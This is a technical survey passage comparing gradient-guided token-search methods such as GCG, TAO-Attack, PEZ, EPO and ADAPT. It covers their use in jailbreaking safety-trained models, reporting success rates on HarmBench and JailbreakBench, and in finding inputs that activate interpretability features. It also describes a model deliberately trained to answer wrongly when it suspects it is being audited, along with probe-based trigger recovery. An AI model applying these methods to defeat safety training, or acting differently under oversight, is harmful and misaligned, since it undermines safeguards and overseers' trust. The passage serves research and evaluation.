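With a shortlist of two, GCG can test both tokens and keep blue, so the misleading estimate adds only one forward pass. With a shortlist of one, it would test only green and, having no other candidate, replace red with it, raising the loss by 0.2. Exact scoring can correct the gradient's ranking only among tokens on the shortlist.

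In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that GCG's ranking by inner product confuses direction with step length, and that large, poorly aligned moves make the search unstable. Their method shortlists the k tokens with the highest cosine, then samples from that shortlist, giving higher probability to tokens with a better first-order estimate.

In the colour example, a shortlist of one would now contain blue. A shortlist of two would contain blue and green, and at the setting Xu and colleagues used, the draw would pick green 73% of the time. Their method still takes length into account, but only among tokens shortlisted by direction. Direction alone is not enough, because a token at (0.95, 0.1), right next to red, would have a perfect cosine of 1 but an estimated change of only −0.125.

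The inner product is the predicted change in the objective, and it would rank tokens correctly if the objective were linear. The criticism is that the prediction is less reliable when the replacement's embedding is far from the current token's, so a search should prefer closer replacements.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the new ranking alone by adding it to two existing searches, GCG and a later version called I-GCG, which can replace several tokens in a step. The task was again to overcome a model's safety training.

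| Search | Ranking | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Inner product | 55% | 702 |
| GCG with weighted sampling | Inner product | 55% | 687 |
| GCG | Direction first | 65% | 620 |
| I-GCG | Inner product | 65% | 582 |
| I-GCG | Direction first | 75% | 496 |

The new method also replaces GCG's uniform draw with a weighted one. The second row is a control for this change, and it shows that weighting alone changed almost nothing, so the improvement probably comes from putting direction first. However, the improvement is small and the evidence for it is weak. All these success rates are multiples of 5%, which would be consistent with 20 test cases, and a ten-point difference would then be only two cases. Changing the objective had a much larger effect in the same experiments, raising success from 65% to 100%.

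A comparison on a more neutral task gives the new ranking less support. *Claudini* (2026) describes tests of 33 earlier search methods, including TAO-Attack. The target was a string of ten random tokens, and the prompt had 15 tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the task measures the search itself. Each method had the same amount of computation, not the same number of steps, which matters because a step can require far more computation in one method than in another. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the 33 was a version of I-GCG.

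None of the 33 earlier methods was close to the limit. AI coding agents rewrote the algorithms and reached about a tenth of the loss of the best earlier method, even after an automatic search had tuned that method's settings. The agents made most of their progress by recombining parts of existing methods and adjusting the settings.

### Moving vectors and rounding them to tokens

Another way to use the gradient is to follow it as soft-prompt tuning does, but round the vectors to tokens along the way. Khashabi and colleagues found that rounding a finished soft prompt usually fails. Rounding after every step can instead undo the step. In the colour example, a small step from red rounds back to red, so the next step starts from red again and the prompt never changes.

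Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, get round this by keeping two versions of the prompt. One consists of continuous vectors, which the search updates. The other consists of the nearest rows of E, and it is there that the search computes the gradient. For a continuous vector p and step size η, each step of their method, PEZ, is

p′ = the row of E nearest to p

p ← p − η × (the gradient at p′)

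At the end, the search returns the tokens that correspond to p′. The idea for this search comes from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. Those networks train better when the training procedure keeps a separate, more precise copy of each weight.

Starting from red with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives p = (0.95, 0.1), and the nearest row is still red. The search keeps this value of p instead of rounding it back to red, so small steps can add up. The second step takes p to (0.9, 0.2). After seven steps, p is (0.65, 0.7), which is nearer to blue than to red. From then on, the search computes the gradient with blue in the prompt.

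PEZ reached blue without testing any candidates, so it would have gone there even if blue had been worse than red. In that case, the gradient at blue might push the vector back. GCG tests each replacement before accepting it, whereas PEZ can correct a bad replacement only afterwards, if the gradient pushes the vector away from it. Each step of PEZ needs only one forward and one backward pass, compared with more than 500 forward passes for GCG.

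The extra copy helped only a little in classifying text. Wen and colleagues tuned prompts for GPT-2 Large to label film reviews. PEZ reached 88.1% accuracy, and a method that rounds after every step reached 87.6%. Accuracy was 80.8% with only a fixed template and 93.4% with a soft prompt. Tuning real tokens therefore achieved much of the soft prompt's improvement over the template, but accuracy was still about five points lower than with the soft prompt.

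Despite that disadvantage, real tokens did better than soft prompts when the prompt had to work in another model. Wen and colleagues also searched for eight tokens that described a given picture, using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as vectors in the same space. They then gave these tokens to the image generator Stable Diffusion and measured how similar the new picture was to the original. On pictures from the web, prompts found by PEZ scored 0.70 and soft prompts scored 0.41, even though the generator used the same text encoder as the CLIP model.

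However, a low CLIP loss did not guarantee a good prompt. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) ran PEZ, GCG and two other token searches on this kind of task. The searches improved the CLIP score well, but prompts from an ordinary image-captioning model often produced pictures closer to the original.

A second group of methods moves the one-hot vector instead of the embedding. To do this, they relax each entry from exactly 0 or 1 to anything in between, as Geisler and colleagues describe. GCG uses the same relaxation only to compute slopes, whereas these continuous methods move to the in-between points. At each position they keep a mixture of tokens, with weights that add up to 1, and gradually shift weight towards the tokens that lower the loss.

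Mixtures can also mislead. Half green and half grey gives 0.5 × (−1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.5, 0), which is a shorter version of red. This mixture might work well in a search because the network responds to it much as it does to red. Choosing the token with the largest weight would give green or grey, neither of which would have the same effect.

In experiments by Zou and colleagues, both kinds of continuous search, PEZ and a mixture method named GBDA, failed to make the model produce any of the 100 target strings word for word. The comparison was hardly fair, because every method ran for 500 steps and PEZ's steps took far less computation than GCG's. PEZ worked on 16 prompts at once, so it used 8,000 forward and backward passes, roughly a tenth of GCG's computation. But *Claudini* equalised the computation, included several continuous methods, and still ranked a relative of GCG first on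 Qwen2.5-7B. Wallace and colleagues had reported in 2019 that a search that moved and rounded vectors converged more slowly than one based on the first-order estimate.

The two routes also need different things from the model. GCG can run with only the V scores at each position and an exact loss for each candidate, without access to the rows of E. PEZ needs those rows to find the nearest one, and it needs g to move the vector. It also depends on a well-chosen step size, a setting GCG doesn't have. PEZ does not require exact scoring, and because it computes every gradient at real tokens, the prompts it sends to the model could be ordinary text. Methods that use mixtures need embedding injection because most of the points they visit match no token.

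### Tokens that change when typed

All these searches work with token IDs, but users normally enter the finished prompt as text. The tokenizer can then split that text into a different token sequence from the one the search found.

Suppose the vocabulary contains "sun", "flower" and "sunflower", and the search has put "sun" at position 4 and "flower" at position 5 of a 20-token prompt. As text, the two tokens form "sunflower", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. If it does, the prompt shrinks to 19 tokens, every later token moves forward one place, and the network receives one embedding instead of two. The search has then measured the loss for a token sequence that nobody can enter as text.

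A vocabulary built from bytes, like that of gpt-oss, can contain tokens that are only part of a character, such as the first two bytes of a three-byte Chinese character. A sequence containing such a token is valid text only if the next byte completes the character.

To fix this, the search converts each candidate to text, tokenizes that text again, and discards the candidate if the token numbers change. This takes far less time than a forward pass, so it makes sense to do it before exact scoring. The check should cover the entire input, because the prompt's last token can also merge with the text that follows it.

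Someone who runs an open model can feed in token numbers directly and skip the check that tokens stay the same when converted to text and back. The random-token tests in *Claudini* required the target tokens to pass this check but did not restrict the prompt tokens, so some of the reported losses may be for token sequences that cannot be typed.

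## How are inputs found that activate an internal feature?

Researchers can also use token search to look for text that activates an internal feature, as a clue to what the feature detects. They may then not be interested in any particular model output.

The simplest feature is a single neuron, which is one number inside a layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, so researchers often study directions instead. A direction is a list of weights w, one for each number in the layer's activation vector x, and the feature's strength is the inner product w · x. One way to get w is to average the activations for texts that show a trait, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and subtract the average for texts that don't, as Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) did in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*.

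A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds thousands of directions at once by learning to rebuild x from a few of them at a time. A single direction, or feature, often responds to one recognisable pattern. Gemma Scope, a public collection of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, provides about 16,000 features per layer for the 2-billion-weight model.

### Searching a corpus or building a text

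The standard way to interpret a feature is to run the model over a large corpus, record the feature's activation at every token, and read the passages where it was highest. One pass through the corpus covers every feature, whereas optimisation needs a separate run for each. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run on one GPU, so covering 16,384 features would take about 15 days for a single layer. For a single newly computed direction, optimisation usually takes less compute than another pass through the corpus.

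A corpus search can only find text that the corpus contains. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, studied a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases introducing an example. It also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which a corpus search would probably miss. A corpus search can also fail to separate patterns that occur together. If all the French texts in a corpus are about cooking, the passages that activate a feature most can't show whether it responds to French or to cooking, but a search that can combine any tokens may show which.

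Cardoso and colleagues add that optimisation gives causal evidence, because it constructs the text that produces the activation. They contrast this with correlational methods, which can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because changing one word in a corpus passage and running the model again is also a causal test.

The main argument for searching a corpus is that people wrote the passages in it. A corpus also shows how often a feature responds and what activates it weakly, as well as what activates it most. Much of the extra activation from optimisation comes from allowing strange text. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers in Pythia-12B and looked for prompts that aligned with them. Optimised prompts aligned better than the best passages from 100 million tokens of text. But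 the corpus passages did slightly better than optimised prompts that were about as probable as ordinary text.

### Activation minus a penalty

To discourage strange text, the objective can include a fluency penalty. Let f(t) be the feature's activation on prompt t, and let C(t) be the average improbability of the prompt's n tokens:

C(t) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | the tokens before it)

The search then maximises

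J(t) = f(t) − λ C(t)

where the weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up for more probable text. Two of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for the "example" neuron show the effect:

| Prompt | f | C | J at λ = 0.1 | J at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

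The second prompt activates the neuron more, but its tokens have a typical probability of about 1 in 2,200, compared with 1 in 32 for the first. It scores higher than the first only when λ is below 0.66.

This objective changes what the search needs from the model. For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the activation is roughly

f = max(0, w · x + b)

where b is a number, usually negative, that keeps the feature at zero unless w · x is large enough. While the feature is active, the slope of f with respect to x is simply w. The backward pass for f therefore starts at the feature's layer, with w as the gradient there, and carries it down to the embeddings to give g. Layers above the feature play no part. The rest works as in GCG, except that the shortlist contains the tokens with the highest scores, because the search is raising the objective.

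When the feature is inactive, the gradient of its activation is zero and can't rank any tokens. Suppose w is (1, 2) and b is −3. At x = (2, 1) the activation is 1, but at x = (1, 0.5) the sum w · x + b is −1, so the activation is 0 and a small change to x leaves it at 0. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by using the sum before the cutoff, whose gradient is still w.

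The user has to supply w, b and the layer, none of which appear in the model's output. The user also has to decide where in the text to measure the activation. Cardoso and colleagues measure it at the last token, while others take the highest value across all tokens.

The penalty is calculated from the probability the model gives each token of the prompt. The forward pass therefore has to continue to the output layer, even if the feature is in an early layer, and the penalty's gradient has to be propagated back from there. A second model can supply these probabilities if it has the same tokenizer. Thompson and colleagues found that a larger model made the resulting prompts easier to understand but took more computation.

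### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

The penalty weight λ is hard to choose in advance because features differ in scale and in how strongly strange text activates them. Thompson and colleagues therefore searched with several values at once. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends GCG from one prompt to a population. They used eight prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

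1. For each prompt, run a backward pass on the objective with that prompt's own λ, and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
2. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist at a random position. This gives 256 candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate to measure its exact activation and improbability.
4. For each of the eight weights, keep the candidate with the highest J.

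Any of the 256 candidates can fill any of the eight places, so a variant of a fluent prompt can replace one that the search had been optimising mainly for activation. The same candidate can also fill several places, and forbidding this made the results substantially worse.

Replacing one token at a time often leaves the population stuck. Every 30 steps, EPO therefore draws a penalty weight at random, keeps the prompt that is best at that weight and discards the other seven. The results get worse at first but are usually better than before within ten steps. A full run of 300 steps scores 76,800 candidates and took about 200 seconds on one GPU. With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

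The output is a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which none is both more probable and more activating than another. It lets the user see how much probability is lost for each gain in activation. In the table above, the method would keep the second prompt at the three smallest weights and the first prompt at the other five.

At an improbability of 4, which is typical for 12 tokens of ordinary text, EPO's prompts activated the "example" neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than anything in 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. But the result depended heavily on the random start. Across 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran EPO once could have missed the pattern entirely.

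EPO found text that activated a neuron in layer 3 of the same model more strongly than the best corpus example did, but Thompson and colleagues still could not work out what the neuron detects. It responded to words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", to numbered list items and to the word "depending".

### ContextBench and two extensions

EPO replaces one token at a time, which makes some improvements hard to reach. If a useful word consists of two tokens, changing only the first may make the text less probable without activating the feature. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces two extensions of EPO meant to solve this by rewriting several tokens at once.

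Every 50 steps, EPO-Assist sends its current prompts to GPT-4o, which looks for a common pattern and writes more natural versions to add to the population. Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some others chosen at random. A second language model, which can use the text on both sides of a gap, then fills in the rest.

The benchmark has three kinds of task: activating features, changing one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different next word, and finding the hidden trigger of a model trained to misbehave. The feature results below come from 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, which Graham and colleagues chose by hand to vary in how often they respond, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to one token or a longer passage. They divided each activation by that of the best corpus example,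 and counted only texts with an improbability between 3 and 9.

| Method | Beat plain EPO (% of features) | Beat the best corpus example (% of features) | Average activation, relative to the best corpus example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain EPO | – | 95.9 | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0 | 94.9 | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0 | 96.9 | 3.79 |
| GCG | 6.3 | 68.8 | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o, given examples and a description | 2.7 | 17.3 | 0.45 |

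All three versions of EPO clearly beat the methods without gradients. The extensions' advantage over plain EPO is much less certain. EPO-Inpainting's 60% win rate against plain EPO has a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%, and the interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%. When the objective was the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest value, EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 53.5% of features, and EPO-Assist did so on 48.5%. GCG did better than all three on that objective.

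The range of allowed text was also wide. An improbability of 9 means a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,100, whereas Thompson and colleagues set the upper limit for ordinary text at 6, or about 1 in 400. Improbability does reflect how natural a text seems. Five people rated the fluency of 80 of the benchmark's story sentences, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of −0.94 with improbability.

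One feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. Texts that GPT-4o wrote from this description barely activated the feature. The texts optimised by EPO showed that the feature mostly responds to the number "1".

In the story task, the objective was the model's preference for one next word over another. EPO sometimes met this objective in unintended ways. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, EPO was supposed to make the model call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It inserted the word "shingles", which made the model expect "rash" in the sense of the skin condition. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO put the target word itself into the sentence eight times.

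In the trigger task, an internal objective worked better than an output objective. Graham and colleagues trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt suggested that somebody was auditing it. When EPO optimised the probability of wrong answers, none of its prompts resembled the real triggers. They then trained a linear probe, a direction w that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, and ran EPO on that direction. The new prompts were much closer to the trigger and produced wrong answers nearly every time. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this method would not help someone who had no idea what the trigger was.

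### Four methods on 486 features

Cardoso and colleagues ran a larger comparison that did not require fluent text. They used 486 sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers between layers 3 and 25, and prompts of about ten tokens. Besides GCG and EPO, they tested BEAST, a beam search that needs no gradient. It builds prompts from left to right, extends each one with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the 128 prompts that activate the feature most.

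The fourth method, ADAPT, combines beam search with gradients. The researchers designed it after finding that GCG's success depended on its starting point and on chance. On a set of hard features, starting from model-written text worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Even when runs had the same starting point, their final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in the corpus.

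ADAPT begins with three separate beam searches, which can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end. It then improves a population of ten prompts over 25 steps. At each step, it randomly chooses whether to take replacement tokens from a gradient shortlist, as in GCG, or from the model's predictions for that position. Prompts from the three searches stay in separate groups, each with at least two places in the population, so small variations of one early success can't fill the population. A fluency penalty applies mainly in the later steps.

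For each pair of methods, the table gives the percentage of the 486 features on which each method achieved a higher activation than the other.

| Pair | First method higher (%) | Second method higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0 | 12.8 |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6 | 21.4 |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4 | 29.6 |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2 | 36.8 |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4 | 43.6 |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2 | 49.8 |

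Among the three older methods, GCG did best in the early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. GCG and BEAST each often succeeded on features where the other failed. ADAPT matched or beat all three in every layer, which suggests that gradients and the model's own predictions supply different useful candidates.

EPO lost to GCG on most features in Cardoso and colleagues' benchmark, although it had beaten GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. ContextBench excluded most of GCG's output as too improbable, while Cardoso and colleagues counted only activation. They also let GCG improve six independent prompts and reported the best, whereas EPO's six prompts tend to become variations of one another. And they ran EPO for 50 steps, a sixth of the original number. Their result is weak evidence of how well EPO finds fluent prompts, which was its original purpose.

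ADAPT can also search for text that activates two features at once. For a feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. If the objective were the sum of the two activations, the search could raise one without raising the other, so the objective combines them to reward balance. Some pairs of features cannot be activated together, for example when each responds only to its own token and the search measures both at the same position.

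### What the fluency penalty achieves

Penalising improbable text when searching for inputs that activate a feature might keep the search from getting stuck, or it might produce prompts that are easier for people to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both possibilities by adding the penalty to GCG.

The first test used GCG on 50 features, mostly hard ones, with the penalty weight λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Larger penalties led to lower activations across the set, so the penalty made the search worse at finding inputs that activate a feature.

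For the second, three people, one of them an author of the paper, rated prompts for 60 features from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GCG with a penalty of λ = 1 scored about the same as GCG without one, and ADAPT scored significantly higher than both. For plain GCG, ratings correlated with activation at 0.645, and prompts that beat the best corpus example were nearly always interpretable, even when they were gibberish as sentences.

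This is good evidence against adding a constant penalty to GCG for this purpose. It doesn't show that probable text is useless, because ADAPT had its own late penalty and took about half of its replacements from the model's predictions. The ratings also measured agreement with what people already knew. Raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples, and a prompt could score 5 only by matching those examples, so one that revealed something missing from the corpus would have scored lower.

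Saini and colleagues give a different reason to keep the penalty. They used EPO to find prompts whose activations pointed away from an unwanted trait, and reduced one measure of agreement with users' opinions from 79.24% to 49.90%. Their strongest prompts were often fragmented or mixed several languages. They therefore treat fluency as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training text, whether or not a person would find the prompt readable.

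### Strong activation on unusual text

An optimised prompt shows how strongly a particular text activates a feature, and anyone with the model can confirm this with one forward pass. Working out what the feature does in ordinary use requires more evidence. Almost only example-related phrases push the "example" neuron's activation above 5, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. If ordinary text rarely takes the neuron above 5, the optimised prompts describe an unusual part of its behaviour, and this can only be checked by measuring its activations on ordinary text.

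An optimised input may even activate the feature through a different path in the network from ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering an image classifier. They added a unit that responded to feathers in natural photographs, and a small detector that made the unit respond to doughnuts instead when it recognised the artificial look of optimised images. Optimising an image for this unit would produce a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the classifier's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

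That network had been deliberately altered to mislead, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered ones. If an optimised image of a cat explained how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. They found that the networks processed the two kinds of image largely along different paths. The same test could be run on a language model by checking whether an optimised prompt and ordinary text activate similar features in the layers below the target. Until someone does this, it is uncertain how far the result applies to text, but it is reasonable to expect the same problem in prompts full of token fragments.

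Experiments on text show that a feature's activation can change even when the subject of a passage does not. Li and colleagues used a search based on GCG to change or add a single token in short texts, trying to switch chosen features on or off. In their main test, on Gemma 2 9B, they could manipulate more than 60% of the chosen features, and about 90% when trying to switch features off. Separate probes on the model's activations still detected the text's original topic almost as often, with the miss rate rising by at most 4.5 percentage points across three models. Replacing a word with a synonym switched none of the chosen features on or off, so the effect came from the search and not from small edits in general.

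The cases where a feature switched off are more informative, because a single new token that switches a feature on may have added the feature's concept to the text, as "goalkeeper" would in a business headline. The probes checked only that the old topic was still there, so they can't rule this out.

Researchers can test an explanation by putting the pattern from the optimised prompt into ordinary sentences. If "exmaple" activates the neuron in a sentence about cooking, and other misspelled words in the same place don't, the evidence for the explanation no longer comes only from the optimised prompt.

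## How good a guide is the token gradient?

GCG tests only replacements that the first-order estimate puts on its shortlist, so a useful token with a poor estimate never reaches exact scoring.

### Why the estimate goes wrong

The estimate is most accurate for tiny moves, but even neighbouring tokens lie some way apart in the embedding space. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) designed its search for glitch tokens around this limitation. These are vocabulary entries that a model fails to repeat when asked, often because they were rare in its training text. The search looked for tokens that made the model most uncertain about its next token when it was asked to repeat them. Starting from one token, it estimated this uncertainty for the 32 nearest tokens, measured it exactly for the eight with the highest estimates, and moved to the one with the highest measured uncertainty.

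Ranking the whole vocabulary instead of the 32 neighbours found far fewer glitch tokens, and larger neighbourhoods generally did worse than smaller ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the estimate becomes less accurate with distance. That is probably true, but glitch tokens also tend to cluster in the embedding space, so a search that stays close to known ones would find more of them even if the estimates were useless. Picking neighbours at random would have distinguished between the two explanations.

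The distance between tokens matters because the objective is not linear between them. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeatedly changed some tokens of an optimised prompt at random and compared Llama-2-7B-Chat's actual loss with a linear estimate from the gradient at each layer. The correlation exceeded 0.8 only after the 14th of the model's 32 layers. A token search makes its estimate at the input, so nonlinearity in all 32 layers can add error. This fits the pattern in ADAPT's benchmark, where GCG did best on features in early layers, although features in late layers may also be harder to activate for other reasons.

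Li, Guo and colleagues also found that an altered gradient can guide token replacements better than the true one. The gradient flows back through each layer along two routes, and in most layers the two contributions partly cancelled. Giving one route less weight raised the share of runs that produced the target text exactly from 54% to 72%, while giving the other less weight lowered it to zero. The altered gradient is no longer the true slope, but the slope only describes the effect of an infinitely small change, and replacing a token is a much larger one.

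The third source of error is interaction between positions. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) studied optimised prompts that look garbled but affect a model in nearly the same way as an ordinary prompt. It replaced one token at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The change was generally larger for optimised prompts than for ordinary ones, so most of the tokens that looked like filler did affect the output. This doesn't prove that positions interact, because each token could affect the output independently.

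### Where the improvements rank

Cardoso and colleagues tested the ranking directly, using prompts saved during their GCG runs. They chose 50 features from all the layers in their benchmark. For each feature they took two runs, the one that ended with the highest activation and the one that ended with the lowest. They then generated 128 new replacements for each saved prompt:

- 64 came from the gradient, drawn at random from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens.
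- 64 came from the model's own predictions, drawn from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability.

They recorded which replacements raised the feature's activation and where the gradient had ranked each one. If the gradient's estimates were perfect, the tokens it ranked highest would be the ones that gave the largest gains.

The 1,024 tokens the gradient proposed were about equally likely to help, whatever their rank. The size of the improvements varied much more by rank, and the best ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

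The 1,024 tokens that showed this even spread were all in the top 0.4% of the ranking, since Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens did produce more improvements. The gradient therefore helps separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but it can't reliably rank the promising ones.

The share of candidates that give large gains also matters more to GCG than the number that give small ones, because each step keeps only the best candidate in the batch. If twenty candidates each raise the activation slightly, the step gains only the increase from the best one.

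Many of the model's own proposals that raised the activation had good gradient ranks, but plenty ranked in the middle, and a second cluster ranked at the very bottom of the vocabulary. The tokens in that cluster were mostly punctuation and formatting. GCG would never have tried them, because it shortlists only the few hundred tokens with the best gradient ranks. ADAPT can still find them among the model's predictions.

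The test may make the gradient look weaker than it is, because the saved prompts came from GCG, which had already made many of the replacements that the gradient favoured. The remaining improvements would more often be ones that the gradient underestimates.

### Starting prompts and luck

The gradient describes only the replacements available from the current prompt, so the starting prompt can determine which improvements the search encounters. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 mostly hard features from the last three layers. They ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, chosen from the six in their main benchmark because they had the highest and lowest average final activation. A language model had written the highest-scoring prompt, and the lowest-scoring one consisted of random tokens.

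The model-written start's 62% win rate is a modest advantage, especially as the two prompts were the best and worst of six on a larger set that included the same features. One prompt of each kind is also too few to establish that model-written text is a better start in general.

Runs from the same prompt also ended with quite different activations. They begin with the same gradients and shortlists, so they diverge only because GCG draws its candidates at random. An early draw that includes one good token can send the search towards a different set of prompts. Several independent runs therefore protect against unlucky draws, which a more accurate gradient would not do.

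### Predicting the gradient without a backward pass

If the gradient only has to pick out a promising part of the vocabulary, a rough substitute might work just as well. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a linear map. The map predicts the direction of the embedding gradient at each position from the activations at one hidden layer, which the forward pass has already computed. The rest of GCG stays the same, including the exact scoring of candidates.

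Fitting the map requires true gradients. For the main benchmark, Ciosek and colleagues collected 16,640 examples by running ordinary GCG on 80 requests and slightly altering the prompts it visited. They then ran both versions of the search for 25 steps on new requests to try to overcome the model's safety training. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are two standard sets of such requests.

| Test set | Model | Exact gradient (% success) | Predicted gradient (% success) | Random tokens, no search (% success) |
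|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.9 | 5.9 |
| HarmBench | Llama-2-7B | 17.2 | 19.4 | 8.1 |
| JailbreakBench | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-2-7B | 21.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

The confidence intervals of the two searches overlap in every row, so the predicted gradient did about as well as the exact one. On a third model, Qwen3-4B, both searches nearly always failed.

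The predicted gradients only loosely matched the true ones. In a related experiment that moved the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B directly, the predicted and true gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.39. Their coordinates had the same sign 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A map fitted on the other test set had a lower similarity (0.33) but a higher success rate (20.7% compared with 12.6%). Similarity to the true gradient was therefore a poor indicator of how useful a prediction was.

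The predicted gradient also made the search 1.5 to 3 times as fast. This is surprising, because backward passes take less than 1% of the computation in GCG's usual settings. A speed-up that large means computing the gradient took between a third and two thirds of the running time. Probably either the batches were much smaller than 512 or the software handled the backward pass inefficiently.

The success rates may be equal because GCG needs only a rough gradient, which the linear map supplies, or because the gradient contributes little and exact scoring would find good replacements among almost any candidates. The random baseline in the table can't distinguish between these explanations, because it fills the prompt with random tokens once and doesn't score anything. Comparison with this baseline shows that the search as a whole is useful, as Ciosek and colleagues point out, but not that the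 gradient contributes to its success.

The map may also have learned something simpler than each prompt's gradient. Every run had the same target, the opening words of a cooperative answer, so a fixed list of tokens that tend to make those words more likely could have produced reasonable shortlists for every request.

### Random proposals with exact scoring

The missing control would keep GCG's exact scoring but draw the candidates at random. *PAL* (2024) comes close. Its main method searches for prompts on a closed model, using an open surrogate model to help choose candidates. A simpler version, RAL, drops the surrogate and draws candidates uniformly at random. RAL did worse than the full method but still succeeded on some requests to Llama-2-7B, at 40% of the cost. This suggests that the surrogate's guidance helped but wasn't always necessary. However, the gradients came from a different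 model than the one being searched, and dropping the surrogate also removed everything else it contributed.

*TROPT* (2026), a software framework that reimplements many token searches, includes RAL as a search that replaces the gradient with a table of random numbers. This search can serve as the control if its other settings match GCG's.

*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) tests a search that proposes tokens at random. The search visits the positions in turn, tries five random tokens at each, and keeps the best one only if it lowers the loss. The task was to make four models, including Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, begin their replies with a given sentence that safety training discourages. The prompt contained no request, only 100 tokens that the search could change. The search had a high success rate within 100,000 exact loss evaluations, fewer than half of the 256,000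 that GCG uses by default.

That budget allows 1,000 random tokens at each position, about 3% of Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, so good replacements must have been fairly common. With 100 tokens to adjust, the search could build up a large effect from many small improvements without finding the best token at any position. Rando and Vaiter's result shows that a gradient was unnecessary for this task, but they did not run GCG on it, so we can't tell how much time a gradient would have saved.

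### Equal computation for every method

*Claudini* gives both kinds of search the much harder task described above, finding a 15-token prompt that makes the model produce ten random tokens. Its fixed computing budget counts a backward pass as two forward passes. For a model with 7 billion weights, the budget would cover nearly 300,000 forward passes on 25 tokens. The table gives the average loss across five models for some of the methods, with their original settings.

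| Method | Source of new tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (best version) | Altered gradient | 3.23 |
| TAO-Attack | Gradient, ranked by direction first | 3.26 |
| GCG | Gradient | 4.43 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient, one position per step | 9.24 |
| LLS | No gradient | 10.51 |
| PEZ | Follows the gradient and rounds | 11.21 |
| PRS | Random blocks of tokens | 12.33 |
| BEAST | The model's predictions | 13.58 |

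LLS did best among the methods without gradients, but more than 20 gradient-based methods and variants had a lower average loss. PRS is the most similar to GCG with random proposals. It also chooses by exact loss, but it changes several neighbouring tokens at once. On Llama-2-7B its loss was 9.82, compared with 4.15 for GCG. If these are averages per target token, as their size suggests, the typical probability of a target token was about 1 in 60 with GCG and about 1 in 18,000 with PRS. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.4, so PRS had barely made progress.

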